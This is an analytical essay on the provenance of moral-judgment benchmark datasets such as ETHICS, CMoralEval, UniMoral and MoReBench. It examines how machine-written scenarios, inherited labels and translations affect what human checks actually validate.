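The first three rows are almost the same fact counted in three ways. If each person matches the models' label 78% of the time, independently of the other, both will match it 61% of the time (0.78 × 0.78), and at least one will match it 95% of the time. Adding annotators would also raise the "at least one" figure. With three per text, the same 78% would give about 99%. An author who reports the "at least one" figure should therefore say how many people labelled each text, and ideally also give the single-judgment figure.

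Both people agreed with the model's label for 611 of the 1,000 texts, and only one of the two did for another 339. These splits make it misleading to say that humans confirmed 95% of the labels, but saying that humans agreed with only 61% would unfairly count the splits as failures of the model.

The last row helps in judging the others. A person matched the models' label more often than another person's. Similarly, in the UltraFeedback test, GPT-4 agreed with the students slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The reason may be that the models' label is usually the most popular reading. Each person would then match it fairly often, but two people who chose something else would usually choose differently from each other. The published figures imply that the two people agreed on a value other than the models' label for only 13 of the 1,000 texts.

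Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that the results apply to easy cases. The two models agreed on only a third of the texts that both had labelled, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of those. People never saw the texts on which the models disagreed. The filter also removed a larger share of texts for some values than for others. The models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled as power, but only 19% of those it had labelled as stimulation. On an ordinary sample of Russian texts, people might well agree with the models less than 78% of the time.

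Chetvergov and colleagues scored 20 language models against the label that ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini had agreed on, even for the 50 texts where neither human annotator chose that label. The abstract correctly says that two human annotators independently labelled every item, but a reader could easily infer that they supplied the answers used for scoring.

The main findings seem fairly reliable in this case. The average score was 68.3% on all 1,000 texts and 70.6% on the 611 where both people had chosen the reference label. The ranking of the models was nearly the same on both sets, and eight recurring confusions between values, such as mistaking universalism for benevolence, appeared in both.

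But these comparisons only drop texts on which people disagreed with the machine label, so they don't show how the models would score against the human labels. The published averages also imply that on the 50 texts where neither person chose the reference label, the tested models still chose it about half the time. The sample is small and some of the annotators may have been wrong, but language models do seem to share some readings that people don't.

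### Two reuses of DailyDilemmas

Two later studies took dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, which Chiu and colleagues had built with GPT-4, and added human work of very different kinds.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested whether models treat a person in a dilemma differently when they must infer the person's race and gender from a logic puzzle instead of reading them in plain words. GPT-4 adapted the original dilemmas for this test by rewriting them in the third person with neutral role words, and people reviewed the result. The researchers dropped any dilemma they couldn't adapt without changing its meaning, which left 100.

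Three annotators then labelled all 100 from scratch. They chose an action after reading only the dilemma, and chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also marked whether the text described the person as good, bad or neutral, and which option would be better for that person. The majority answer became the label.

Annotators agreed closely on which option benefits the person (Fleiss' kappa 0.92) but much less on which action to choose (0.32, or 0.36 after they had read the consequences). Any two annotators chose the same action 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. This disagreement is expected, because GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas to have no right answer. A yes/no check could have hidden it, because an annotator who preferred one action might still have accepted the other as reasonable.

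Shafiei and colleagues sensibly used the benefit label as their reference label. Human annotators assigned it to items that GPT-4 had written and then rewritten. Some machine influence remains, because the annotators saw the bad consequences, which GPT-4 invented in DailyDilemmas. If staying silent leads to a dismissal in a story, that outcome may affect the annotator's view of who benefits.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared how 17 models answer a morality questionnaire with the advice they give on dilemmas from DailyDilemmas. They randomly sampled dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty to one's group. One author then read the sample and cut it to 123 by removing unclear dilemmas, such as a choice between donating flowers to a hospital and to an old people's home.

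The author's reading probably improved the test, but GPT-4 wrote all 123 dilemmas. If a later paper called them "manually curated", that would be accurate, but some readers would think a person had written or labelled them.

DailyDilemmas had too few dilemmas about authority and purity, so Jung and colleagues made 104 more from Reddit posts. They shortlisted posts with a similarity search, then gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, five examples from DailyDilemmas and had it turn the posts into dilemmas. For authority, GPT-4o also had to state whether the action it named was "pro-authority". The same author checked that the dilemmas fitted the topic and that GPT-4o had converted the posts correctly. The situations came from people's lives, but GPT-4o wrote the text that the test uses, in a style copied from another model.

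GPT-4o also judged whether each model's advice favoured the action in question. Two authors labelled 100 of the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 88. Seventeen models answering 227 dilemmas in five runs would give about 19,000 answers, so people labelled roughly one in 200. Unlike ValuePrism's workers, the two authors were checking how well GPT-4o judged, and the study's scores still come from GPT-4o.

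### How practitioners describe their checks

Many developers do less checking than this. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 specialists in responsible AI, all in the United States, between May and August 2024. Most of the builders worked with text. The study gives some idea of what "human-reviewed" can mean inside a company, though it isn't about moral datasets and practice may have changed since.

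The most common check was looking through some of the data by hand, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One described generating a dataset and scrolling through it to see whether it made sense. Another looked at examples every few weeks. Participants admitted that it was hard to keep such checks consistent across team members. A few had run small studies with experts such as doctors. One participant's team sorted its data by the generating model's own confidence and treated anything above 90% as high quality, though the participant noted that the logic was circular.

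Participants said their companies put producing data ahead of checking it. One said people "just don't want to do" the checking because everything was so urgent.

Kapania and colleagues also found that several participants did not think of a model's scores as synthetic data, or as data at all, until later in the interview. Someone with their initial view could document every machine-written scenario in a dataset and still, in good faith, leave out that a model supplied the labels.

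## Translating and lengthening moral scenarios

A label applies to the text that the labeller read. Suppose a person reads "I missed my sister's wedding" and labels it "wrong". A researcher then has a language model expand the sentence into a paragraph, and the model adds that the narrator was in hospital that day. If the researcher copies the old label to the paragraph, the dataset then contains a hospital patient's absence labelled "wrong", although the person who gave that label never read about the hospital.

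An *inherited label* is one that a person or model gave to an earlier version of a text and that a dataset builder copied to a later version. Inherited labels often still fit, but someone has to read the later version to find out. If the model had added only the weather and the name of the church when it expanded the sentence into a paragraph, nearly everyone would give both the same label.

The translator of a moral scenario, now often a model, chooses every word of the new version. Even if the translation is perfect, the label still reflects the judgment of people who read the scenario in its original language, and readers of the translation may disagree. A bilingual checker who confirms that a Vietnamese scenario matches the English has not judged the label.

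Researchers can limit what a rewriting model may change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) told a model to add a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, and to leave every event, action and outcome unchanged. A verdict on the original text is more likely to fit a version rewritten under that rule, though even one added sentence could sway a reader.

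### ETHICS, from single sentences to long dilemmas

*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 2,170 moral scenarios of three lengths, in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. It started from ETHICS, a 2020 dataset of human-labelled English scenarios that several benchmark suites also include.

The shortest version, ETHICS-BASE, consists of single sentences, each with a two-way judgment. The paragraph version, ETHICS-PRO, adds context and moral reasoning written by a model such as ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues credit this version to *Oops, Did I Just Say That?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on finding and repairing unethical suggestions by language models. The longest version, ETHICS-MAX, consists of document-length dilemmas. Each draws on ethics based on virtue, duty and consequences, and has three possible answers.

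| Stage | Who or what wrote the text | Who or what gave the label | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS-BASE | People | People | Nothing further in English |
| ETHICS-PRO | A model, building on the short item | Not stated, probably inherited | No check of the new text against the label |
| ETHICS-MAX | Not stated | Not stated | No check of the answers |
| Translation into other languages | DeepSeek, a Chinese model | Inherited from the English | Bilingual annotators verified the translations |
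| Filtering | No new text | No new labels | Not stated who or what decided which scenarios were ambiguous |

The labels of ETHICS-MAX can't be copies of the original labels, because a judgment between two options doesn't determine which of three answers is correct. Someone or something must have chosen the new correct answers, but Zhou and colleagues don't say who or what.

They also give two accounts of where the long dilemmas came from. They write in the methods section that they expanded the paragraph versions, but in the introduction that they built the dilemmas from Moral Stories, a crowdsourced collection of short narratives. For Moral Stories, they cite Scherrer and colleagues, who made a different dataset, MoralChoice. People wrote Moral Stories, whereas language models wrote most of MoralChoice, so a reader can't tell whether these texts began with people or with a model.

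The human work that Zhou and colleagues describe went into the translations. After the bilingual annotators had verified DeepSeek's output, the team compared it with Google Translate's to find inconsistencies and cultural mismatches. They also removed scenarios with conflicting or ambiguous moral content. This may have removed some scenarios whose labels no longer fitted, since a paragraph that conflicts with its label would probably look ambiguous, but it is unknown how many.

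The difference matters for one of the main results. In English, GPT-4 scored 96.5% on the sentences, 84.8% on the paragraphs and 91.1% on the long dilemmas. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to more complex context, and the recovery to the moral principles that the long texts state. Both explanations are plausible, but labels that no longer fit would also lower the score. If GPT-4 judged the paragraphs as well as the sentences, and one label in eight had become wrong, it would score about 85%.

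Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, on their English data. It then scored 94.2% on the English sentences but only 84.6% on the paragraphs, where GPT-4's score was nearly the same. Wrong labels could explain why two such different models scored so similarly on the paragraphs, although both may just have found the same paragraphs hard.

On the other hand, wrong labels should lower the most accurate models' scores the most, because those models have the most correct answers that could be marked wrong. GPT-4, the most accurate on the sentences, lost 11.7 points, less than GPT-3.5 (14.5) or Llama-3-70B (17.2). So the paragraphs were probably also harder than the sentences, at least for the weaker models. Having a few people label a hundred of the English paragraphs from scratch would do much to settle the question.

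Comparisons between languages are more reliable because every language has the same labels. A wrong label in the English set is equally wrong in the Vietnamese set, so label errors can't easily explain why GPT-4 scored 96.5% on the English sentences and 86.7% on the Vietnamese ones. GPT-4 may reason less well in Vietnamese, or the translation may have lost something, a possibility that Zhou and colleagues list among their limitations. Vietnamese speakers may also reject some of the English labels, and GPT-4 may have lost points for agreeing with the speakers. Nobody asked Vietnamese speakers for their own judgments, so the scores can't rule this out.

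### How ChatGPT and annotators made CMoralEval

An inherited label can also come from a dataset made using both human and model work. *CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) is a moral test for Chinese language models. It draws on 833 episodes of a Chinese television program about moral stories and 229 examples of moral failings in society from newspapers and academic papers. The test has 30,388 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, built from 7,597 templates.

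Yu and colleagues describe the dataset as the product of manual annotation, and also say that ChatGPT 3.5 assisted. Their appendix includes the prompts, which show how they divided the work:

1. ChatGPT wrote three scenes from each program summary or newspaper example.
2. An annotator picked a character in the scene and summed up, in a phrase, something morally sound for that character to do.
3. ChatGPT turned the phrase into a rule of thumb, following five examples from Social Chemistry 101.
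4. For the dilemmas, which are about half of the questions, ChatGPT supplied reasons for breaking the rule.
5. ChatGPT wrote action A, which follows the rule, and action B, which breaks it. It also continued the story, and this continuation supplied a third, morally neutral option.

Action A is the best choice because the prompt told ChatGPT to make it follow the rule, so the right answer was fixed before the options were written. A person decided what the rule should favor, and a model wrote nearly all of the words.

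The checking was much more thorough than in most datasets of this kind. Yu and colleagues employed 15 students as annotators and three experts as reviewers. At least one other annotator had to confirm each batch, and the experts then reviewed the data again. One criterion required action B to violate at least one of five principles, such as goodness or filial piety, that the team drew from Chinese tradition. Only 1.2% of the data failed that criterion at first. The labels are best described as human-checked, with a person's judgment at the start. Yu and colleagues don't report having anyone answer the finished questions without knowing the intended answer.

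One of their examples shows what such a label can mean. A retired chef gives her family weekly cooking lessons, and the rule is that teaching children to bake pastries is enjoyable. Action A is to teach them, and action B, which counts as a violation of goodness, is to teach them nothing. Most people would probably agree that A is nicer, but far fewer would say that a grandmother who skips the lesson has done wrong.

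Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated CMoralEval into five other languages and used it as a source of Chinese moral judgments, with labels provided by Chinese annotators. The annotators did play a large part in the labelling, but ChatGPT wrote the options, and the examples showing it what a rule looks like came from a dataset based on Reddit and Dear Abby. CMoralEval is therefore a less purely Chinese sample of moral judgment than the paper's description suggests.

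### A "human baseline" for rewritten stories

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, changed CMoralEval much more. To compare it with posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, they turned its questions into first-person stories that end by asking for a verdict on the narrator. They filtered heavily, keeping only questions with a clear moral conflict, which left 1,048 stories. In their description of the datasets, they name the models that translated the stories but don't say who or what rewrote them.

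To compare models with people, Li and colleagues needed to know how often people would condemn the narrators. They report a "human baseline" of 50%, derived by converting CMoralEval's right answers into verdicts of guilty or not guilty. All 13 models they tested condemned a smaller share of narrators, 29.7% on average, and they conclude that the models are more lenient than humans.

The conclusion isn't well supported for these stories. Every CMoralEval question has one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it, so the 50% probably reflects how often the narrator of a converted story takes the wrong one. No group of people read the 1,048 stories and condemned half of the narrators. Similarly, the share of false statements in a true-or-false exam doesn't tell us how many a typical student would mark as false.

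The question also changed. In CMoralEval it is which of three actions is the most or least appropriate, and in the stories it is whether the narrator acted wrongly. Someone can fail to do the best thing without deserving blame, so a model that answered both questions sensibly could look lenient. The grandmother fails in this way when she skips the cooking lesson, though the filter would presumably have removed her case.

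A first-person story also includes details that a multiple-choice option doesn't. In one story, the administrator of a discussion site has deleted every thread about a controversial public figure. He explains that he was trying to keep things balanced and mentions that many users think he should have stayed neutral. A reader might well take his motive into account, but the story's verdict is inherited from people who checked a differently written question.

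The evidence from Reddit is better because the baseline of 53.6% comes from commenters who had read and judged the actual posts, though Li and colleagues rightly warn that these commenters are a self-selected group. Of the 13 models, 12 fell below that baseline, with an average of 39.6%.

The study's main finding doesn't depend on either baseline or on CMoralEval's labels, because Li and colleagues compared each model with itself as they varied the language of the story and the language in which the model reasoned. On the Chinese stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share of narrators condemned by 6.9 percentage points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.3.

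### How well moral content survives translation

The strongest evidence in favor of inherited labels comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish for about $200. Several trained annotators had already labelled each post for the moral concerns it expresses: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

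Skórski then tested the translations in several ways. A program that scores how close two sentences are in meaning, even across languages, gave the originals and their translations an average of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Claude Sonnet reviewed about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts and found no problems in 94.6% of them. The same model had written the translations, which makes its review weaker evidence of their quality.

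The most informative test used classifiers, which are small models trained to predict the labels. Skórski trained one set on the English posts and another on the Polish ones, using the same labels for both, and measured how often each classifier ranked a post with a given label above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For care in the Reddit posts, the English classifier scored 0.850 and the Polish one 0.843. Across 50 combinations of label and topic, the median gap was 0.018 and the largest was 0.047. When Skórski fully retrained a different model on each language, the gaps he reports were below 0.02.

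The Polish text retains nearly all the cues a classifier needs to predict the English labels. This is good evidence that machine translation does not scramble moral language, especially since these posts were full of slang, sarcasm and insults, which ought to be hard to translate.

It's less clear that Polish readers would choose the same labels. Both classifiers were scored against the judgments of people who had read the English, so a systematic difference in Polish opinion wouldn't appear in the results. Skórski acknowledges this and suggests having native speakers relabel a sample. Authority had the largest gaps, which he attributes to real cultural differences in how Poles talk about authority. New Polish labels would also test that explanation.

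The labels in this study also record which moral concerns a post expresses, not whether anyone acted wrongly. They may survive translation better than verdicts, since a verdict can depend on one loaded word. Skórski quotes a Reddit user who asked whether he was wrong for "sleeping with" a woman to break up a couple, which Claude translated with a coarser Polish verb. The post expresses the same moral concerns in both languages, but the narrator sounds worse in Polish.

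Li and colleagues give similar examples from English and Chinese to show that a good translation can get a low similarity score. In one, YouTube became the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat link, which presumably makes no moral difference. In another, a sister-in-law who "lives at home" while her mother pays many of her bills became one who "lies flat" at home, Chinese slang for having given up on ambition. The translations may be good, but "lies flat" adds a small judgment that is absent from the English.

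Better checks can reduce this problem. For *HistoiresMorales* (2025), a French version of Moral Stories, people refined the machine translations in several rounds and adapted names and activities to French life. The labels are still inherited, but native speakers assessed whether the stories fitted moral values commonly held in France, a step missing from the checks Zhou and colleagues describe.

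### Collecting new labels in each language

Another solution is to translate the scenario and then ask for new judgments. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) did this for UniMoral, a dataset in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three people judged each scenario in each language, choosing between two actions without seeing a proposed answer. For some scenarios, they also explained their choice and rated the principles behind it.

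Language models wrote most of the scenarios. Kumar and Jurgens started with 16 dilemmas from established psychological tests, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote 144 new ones in the same style. A later Llama model rephrased Reddit posts as dilemmas, and 200 of these went into the dataset. The models also wrote the two actions for each scenario. SeamlessM4T, a translation model, then translated the scenarios into the other five languages, and people checked the translations.

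UniMoral therefore has more machine-written text than the translated ETHICS sentences but more reliable labels. If the Hindi translation changes the tone of a scenario, the label still fits because the Hindi annotators are responding to the changed version. Their answers can't show what Hindi speakers would have thought of the English original, or which dilemmas they would have written themselves. Three people may well split two to one on a hard dilemma, so some of the majority labels would be different with another three annotators.

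Farid and colleagues call UniMoral "natively available" in all six languages, but only its labels are native. The scenarios in the five languages other than English are machine translations from English. They found that 13 models matched UniMoral's labels best in English, with an average score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. They conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the labels can be the main explanation for these differences. UniMoral does address the origin of the labels, because each language has its own, but it can't rule out translation, because the scenarios are translated. The case against translation has to rest on evidence such as their separate analysis, which finds that their own translations largely preserve meaning.

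In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people to write morals for stories rather than choose between two given options. They collected these morals in 14 pairings of language and culture and compared models' answers with them.

New labels are expensive, though, and not every study needs them. *Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) studies whether small models can learn to put one value above another. GPT-4o wrote 12,000 dilemmas, each with a conflict between two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy). Each dilemma has two options, and the label records which value each option favors. The researchers looked through some of the data and found options that didn't match their value or had the wrong label. They then had a Gemini model review all the dilemmas, and it proposed edits to 4,055 of them, about a third. Google Translate produced the Hindi, Arabic,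 Spanish and Chinese versions, and people checked a small sample.

Agarwal and Choudhury describe these translations as "controlled linguistic variants, not culturally localized dilemmas". They rightly say that the results, which rely on copied labels, test whether a model behaves consistently across languages but don't show that a dilemma has the same moral meaning in every culture.

Their labels are also easier to carry over into a translation than verdicts are. People in Delhi and Madrid may disagree about whether a teenager should tell her parents that her brother is lying about his homework, yet agree that telling them is the more honest option. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to put honesty above justice, it chose the option labelled as honest in 85.8% of the English dilemmas and 92.2% of the Chinese ones, so those labels evidently still fit after translation into Chinese. The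 figure for Hindi was only 61.8%, which could be due to the translation or the model's command of Hindi.

The team also made a test set without GPT-4o. Six colleagues helped write 20 dilemmas for each pair of values, and two people checked each dilemma and its labels. If they disagreed, the researchers revised the dilemma after a discussion. The set is small, with 60 dilemmas compared to 12,000, but it lets the researchers check whether a model has learned something about honesty and autonomy or only how GPT-4o tends to write about them.

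## Rebuilding scenarios into new tasks and training models on the labels

Researchers can also keep a scenario as it is and ask something new about it. For instance, they could use GPT-4's dilemma about the unwelcome dinner to test whether a model notices everything that matters to the choice. They would first need a list of those considerations. If moral philosophers write the list, the new test combines their expertise with a situation that GPT-4 invented.

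A short description of such a test is likely to mention the philosophers, because their work is the new part. A reader may then assume that the philosophers also wrote the scenarios, or at least that a person did, even if everything in the description is true.

### What went into MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind. It measures how well language models reason about moral dilemmas, whichever option they choose. People wrote a rubric for each of its 1,000 scenarios, listing at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, for a total of 23,018 criteria.

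The tested model advises a person in 586 scenarios and acts on its own in the other 414. The team took adviser scenarios from DailyDilemmas, which GPT-4 wrote, and agent scenarios from AIRiskDilemmas, which Claude wrote. A third group, labelled "Expert Written", supplies scenarios for both roles. It draws on ethics research, cases from a student debating competition called the Ethics Bowl, and Ethics Unwrapped, a collection of case studies at the University of Texas.

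The team also made longer versions of scenarios from the two datasets. They prompted a model to keep the setting and the final question but make the choice harder, with conflicting loyalties, time pressure and incomplete information. They also asked it to give the main characters first names and write 300 to 400 words. They used a nearly identical prompt to turn the expert cases into dilemmas with two options. The team doesn't name the model used with either prompt.

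So "Expert Written" describes a case's origin better than the text that models read. In one published example, a federal judge must sentence an executive who stole $50 million from employees' pension funds. The judge can choose only five years or 25, and has made a promise to the defendant's daughter, a former student. The prompt asked for a choice between two options and for conflicting loyalties, and the example has both. Without the original case, a reader can't tell which details an ethicist wrote.

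Of the 53 experts who wrote the criteria, about 64% had a doctorate, counting law degrees, and the others had professional experience related to moral philosophy. Most (83%) came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. They gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important) and assigned it to one of five dimensions, such as identifying the relevant considerations or avoiding harmful advice. A second expert then edited each rubric, and the research team reviewed the result.

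GPT-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, decides whether a response meets each criterion. A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the reverse.

| Part of MoReBench | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| Seeds for the adviser scenarios | Crowd workers, for Social Chemistry 101 |
| Short adviser scenarios | GPT-4, for DailyDilemmas |
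| Seeds for the agent scenarios | Unclear: short questions about AI risk that a model may have written |
| Short agent scenarios | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for AIRiskDilemmas |
| Longer versions of both | A model that the team doesn't name |
| Cases behind the "Expert Written" scenarios | Writers of ethics research, debate cases and case studies |
| "Expert Written" scenarios as tested | Apparently a model, working from those cases |
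| Criteria, weights and dimensions | One expert, with a second expert and the research team as reviewers |
| Verdict on whether a response meets a criterion | GPT-oss-120b |

A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, reuses 150 scenarios for another task, with new criteria each written to fit one of five ethical theories, such as Kant's. Fifty scenarios come from the adviser group, 50 from the agent group and 50 from the expert cases, so GPT-4 or Claude first wrote about two thirds of them.

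### Machine-written details in human-written criteria

The parts in the table aren't fully independent, because experts wrote criteria for the scenario they were given, and the team told them to make each criterion highly specific to it. A detail that a model invented can therefore end up in a criterion that a person wrote.

The paper includes a full rubric for one of the longer adviser scenarios. In the scenario, the reader leads a climbing team in the Himalayas that hopes to collect medical data near a summit. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Maya, a physiologist and Alex's close friend, wants to continue. Turning back would put years of grant funding at risk, and the weather leaves only minutes to decide.

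Much of this follows the prompt, including the first names, the divided loyalties and the time pressure. The final question is still whether to risk "a potential fall", although the danger in the longer text is altitude sickness. The prompt required the model to keep the original question, so the fall is probably left over from GPT-4's shorter dilemma.

Eight of the rubric's 20 criteria mention Alex, Maya, the altitude sickness, the grant or the possible medical treatment. One gives credit for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, and another penalises a recommendation to leave Alex behind with Maya. These eight carry 20 of the 51 points in absolute weight, so about 39% of the score for this scenario depends on details that a model probably wrote.

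The criteria are mostly sensible. Ignoring Alex's symptoms would be bad reasoning, and the philosopher was right to include them. But the model, not the philosopher, made altitude sickness part of the scenario. If it had given the team a broken radio instead, the philosopher would presumably have written several criteria about the radio.

The rewriting also seems to have raised the scores. The 14 tested models' final answers averaged 69.7 on the short scenarios and 74.1 on the longer ones, even though the rewriting model had been prompted to make the dilemmas harder to decide. One likely reason is that a longer scenario contains more considerations for a model to pick up and repeat. The 4.4-point gap is larger than the 1.1 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.3) and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (73.2). This doesn't make the comparison between those two models unfair, because both answered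 the same scenarios, but their scores partly reflect how much detail the rewriting model supplied.

### How the team describes the scenarios

The main text, the appendices and the card that describes the released data give different parts of this history.

| Where | Short scenarios | Longer versions | "Expert Written" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | From DailyDilemmas and AIRiskDilemmas | Synthetic | From ethics sources, then used to generate dilemmas |
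| Appendices | Scenarios from the two datasets, which the team expanded | Full rewriting prompt, no model named | Full rewriting prompt, no model named |
| Dataset card | Source dataset given for every row | Original prompts extended to generate more detail | Mostly from real-world news and case collections |

None of the three mentions that GPT-4 wrote DailyDilemmas or that Claude wrote AIRiskDilemmas. The main text describes the two datasets by subject, and accurately presents DailyDilemmas as covering topics on which people ask each other for advice. The word "synthetically" appears only where the team describes the longer versions, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the short ones weren't synthetic.

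The team certainly knew the history, since Yu Ying Chiu is the first author of *DailyDilemmas*, the paper on AIRiskDilemmas and *MoReBench*, and both earlier papers explain the role of the models. The team may have thought a citation was enough. That is probably true for specialists, but other readers would have to open two more papers to find out who wrote the scenarios.

The released data are better than most merged datasets in one respect, because every row has columns for its source and type. A user can quickly separate the DailyDilemmas scenarios from the rest, but the columns are less helpful for the expert cases, whose source names begin with "expert_written". Someone who selects those rows to get a human-written subset will get text that a model has probably rewritten.

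In their introduction and conclusion, Chiu, Lee and colleagues are careful to call the criteria "human-written" and the scenarios "real-world-inspired". Public summaries are less precise. Scale AI, a data company whose researchers helped to build the benchmark, describes it in a blog post as "1,000 real-world dilemmas". The post first credits the experts with curating the criteria, but a few paragraphs later it introduces the whole benchmark as "Curated by a panel of 53 philosophy experts". The experts flagged harmful scenarios, but the paper describes no other role for them in choosing the 1,000.

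The post's main example is an AI chess tutor that must decide whether to give its students fewer hints. This is one of the longer agent scenarios, so Claude wrote the first version and an unnamed model expanded it. The tutor, the academy and its worried head coach are fictional.

A longer post by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), also titled *MoReBench*, is more precise. They name both source datasets, call only the criteria human-written, and explain that a model does the grading. They don't say who or what wrote the scenarios in those datasets.

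*DailyDilemmas* used the phrase "real-world" before MoReBench did. It applied the phrase to the kind of dilemma it studies, and stated in the next paragraph that GPT-4 had created its dilemmas. The later descriptions kept "real-world" but did not mention GPT-4.

### What the experts' criteria add

There is still a good case for building benchmarks the way MoReBench does. Unlike scores on DailyDilemmas, its scores don't depend on GPT-4's lists of values. Its standard of good reasoning comes from people who were free to disagree with GPT-4 about what matters in a dilemma. A university could do something similar by having software draft exam questions and a professor write the marking scheme.

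Machine-written scenarios also have practical advantages. Chiu and colleagues argue that generated dilemmas avoid the privacy problems of using people's confessions from Reddit. Models can write about situations that few people have faced, such as an AI agent that must decide whether to deceive its designers.

The team tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. Six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for 30 scenarios, and five others wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of high-quality arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while scores differed significantly between the three quality levels. The rubrics therefore seem to reward good reasoning more than a particular choice. Because GPT-oss-120b also graded the experts' arguments, the experiment tested the judge as well as the rubrics.

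The verdicts are the weaker part of the human standard. To choose a judge, the team had two experts independently grade 300 model answers to 100 scenarios, producing 7,176 verdicts each. They treated one expert's verdicts as correct and scored the candidate judges on F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100. GPT-oss-120b scored 77.2 overall, while the two experts scored 74.9 when checked against each other. By this measure, the model grades as well as a second expert, at a cost of $1.91 for the whole comparison.

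The team also reports a kappa of 0.75 between the two experts and calls it excellent. That is hard to reconcile with the cross-check's F1 of about 75, which normally corresponds to a kappa near 0.5. If the lower kappa is right, experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the criterion is clear.

After that comparison, GPT-oss-120b did the grading alone. The published results cover 500 scenarios and 14 models, or roughly 160,000 verdicts on the models' reasoning traces (what they write before answering) and about as many on their final answers. GPT-oss-120b was also one of the 14 models, but its grading doesn't seem to have favoured its own final answers, which scored 69.9, below the average of 72.3.

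The origin of a scenario seems to have made little difference to the average score. Final answers averaged 71.8 on scenarios from DailyDilemmas, 72.0 on those from AIRiskDilemmas and 73.9 on the expert cases. These scores are mildly reassuring, but they don't compare machine-written text with human-written text, because a model appears to have rewritten the expert cases too. A small set of dilemmas written entirely by people, with rubrics from the same experts, would allow that comparison.

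The experts' criteria also can't correct the choice of situations. If GPT-4 and Claude rarely write dilemmas about religious duty or caring for a disabled relative, no rubric will add them. The scenarios also present only two options, though in life there is often a third. In one dilemma, the choice was whether to give away medical tests or charge for them. The response from Qwen3-30B, one of the tested models, called this a false dilemma and suggested free tests for the poorest people and a small charge for everyone else.

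### From labels to a trained model to new labels

Machine labels can also influence a new dataset without anyone copying a row, as when one researcher trains a model on the labels and another uses that model to label different texts.

Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido, a model based on Flan-T5, to do four tasks using ValuePrism. Given a situation, it can suggest a value, right or duty. Given a situation and a value, it can judge whether the value is relevant, judge whether it supports or opposes the action, and explain the connection. The four tasks had about 1.1 million examples, 437,000 of them about relevance. The answers came from GPT-4's output, except in the "not relevant" examples.

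Training the three-billion-parameter version of Kaleido took 19 hours on two graphics processors. Sorensen and colleagues released the model openly in five sizes but share the ValuePrism dataset only on request. A researcher can therefore use Kaleido without requesting the dataset or reading the datasheet that explains GPT-4's role.

The full Kaleido system proposes 100 values, rights and duties for a situation, scores each for relevance, and drops the weak and repetitive ones. Crowd workers compared the resulting lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations, and the three largest versions of Kaleido beat GPT-4 on accuracy, coverage and overall preference. A model trained on machine labels can evidently improve on the model that produced those labels. People liked the lists less without the relevance filter, so the relevance scores carry useful information, even though many of the training labels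 came from a rule of thumb.

The researchers already use Kaleido as a measuring instrument. They apply it to other datasets and philosophical frameworks, and they use the contrasting values it produces to help explain why people make different decisions.

Suppose another researcher collects 10,000 forum posts, runs Kaleido on them and saves the answers. One post might describe honking ten times at a driver who cut in. For that situation, Kaleido lists courtesy as a value against honking and a "duty to express displeasure" as one in favor. The new dataset then has human-written items and machine labels. A lineage graph of datasets would link it only to the forum, because it contains no text from ValuePrism. A search for copied text would not find the connection either. The full history runs from GPT-4 to ValuePrism to Kaleido to the new labels. To show it, the graph would need to include models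 as well as datasets, with an arrow to each model from its training data.

It is also easy to misapply the human checks to labels from a trained model. The 91% approval rate for ValuePrism applies to GPT-4's output. Kaleido's labels can be worse, depending on the model's size, and people rejected far more of the smallest version's support/oppose labels than of GPT-4's. A paper that reports Kaleido labels without the model's size therefore omits important information. Kaleido was trained on short descriptions of actions, so it may also do worse on a long forum post or a conversation.

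Researchers already label data with trained models in this way. Chetvergov and colleagues used ValueLlama to label the Russian texts in their study, and Sun, Li and colleagues used PairRM instead of GPT-4 to judge UltraFeedback's answers. Both papers name the model that gave the labels, but readers who want to know whose judgments it learned from have to look up how it was trained.

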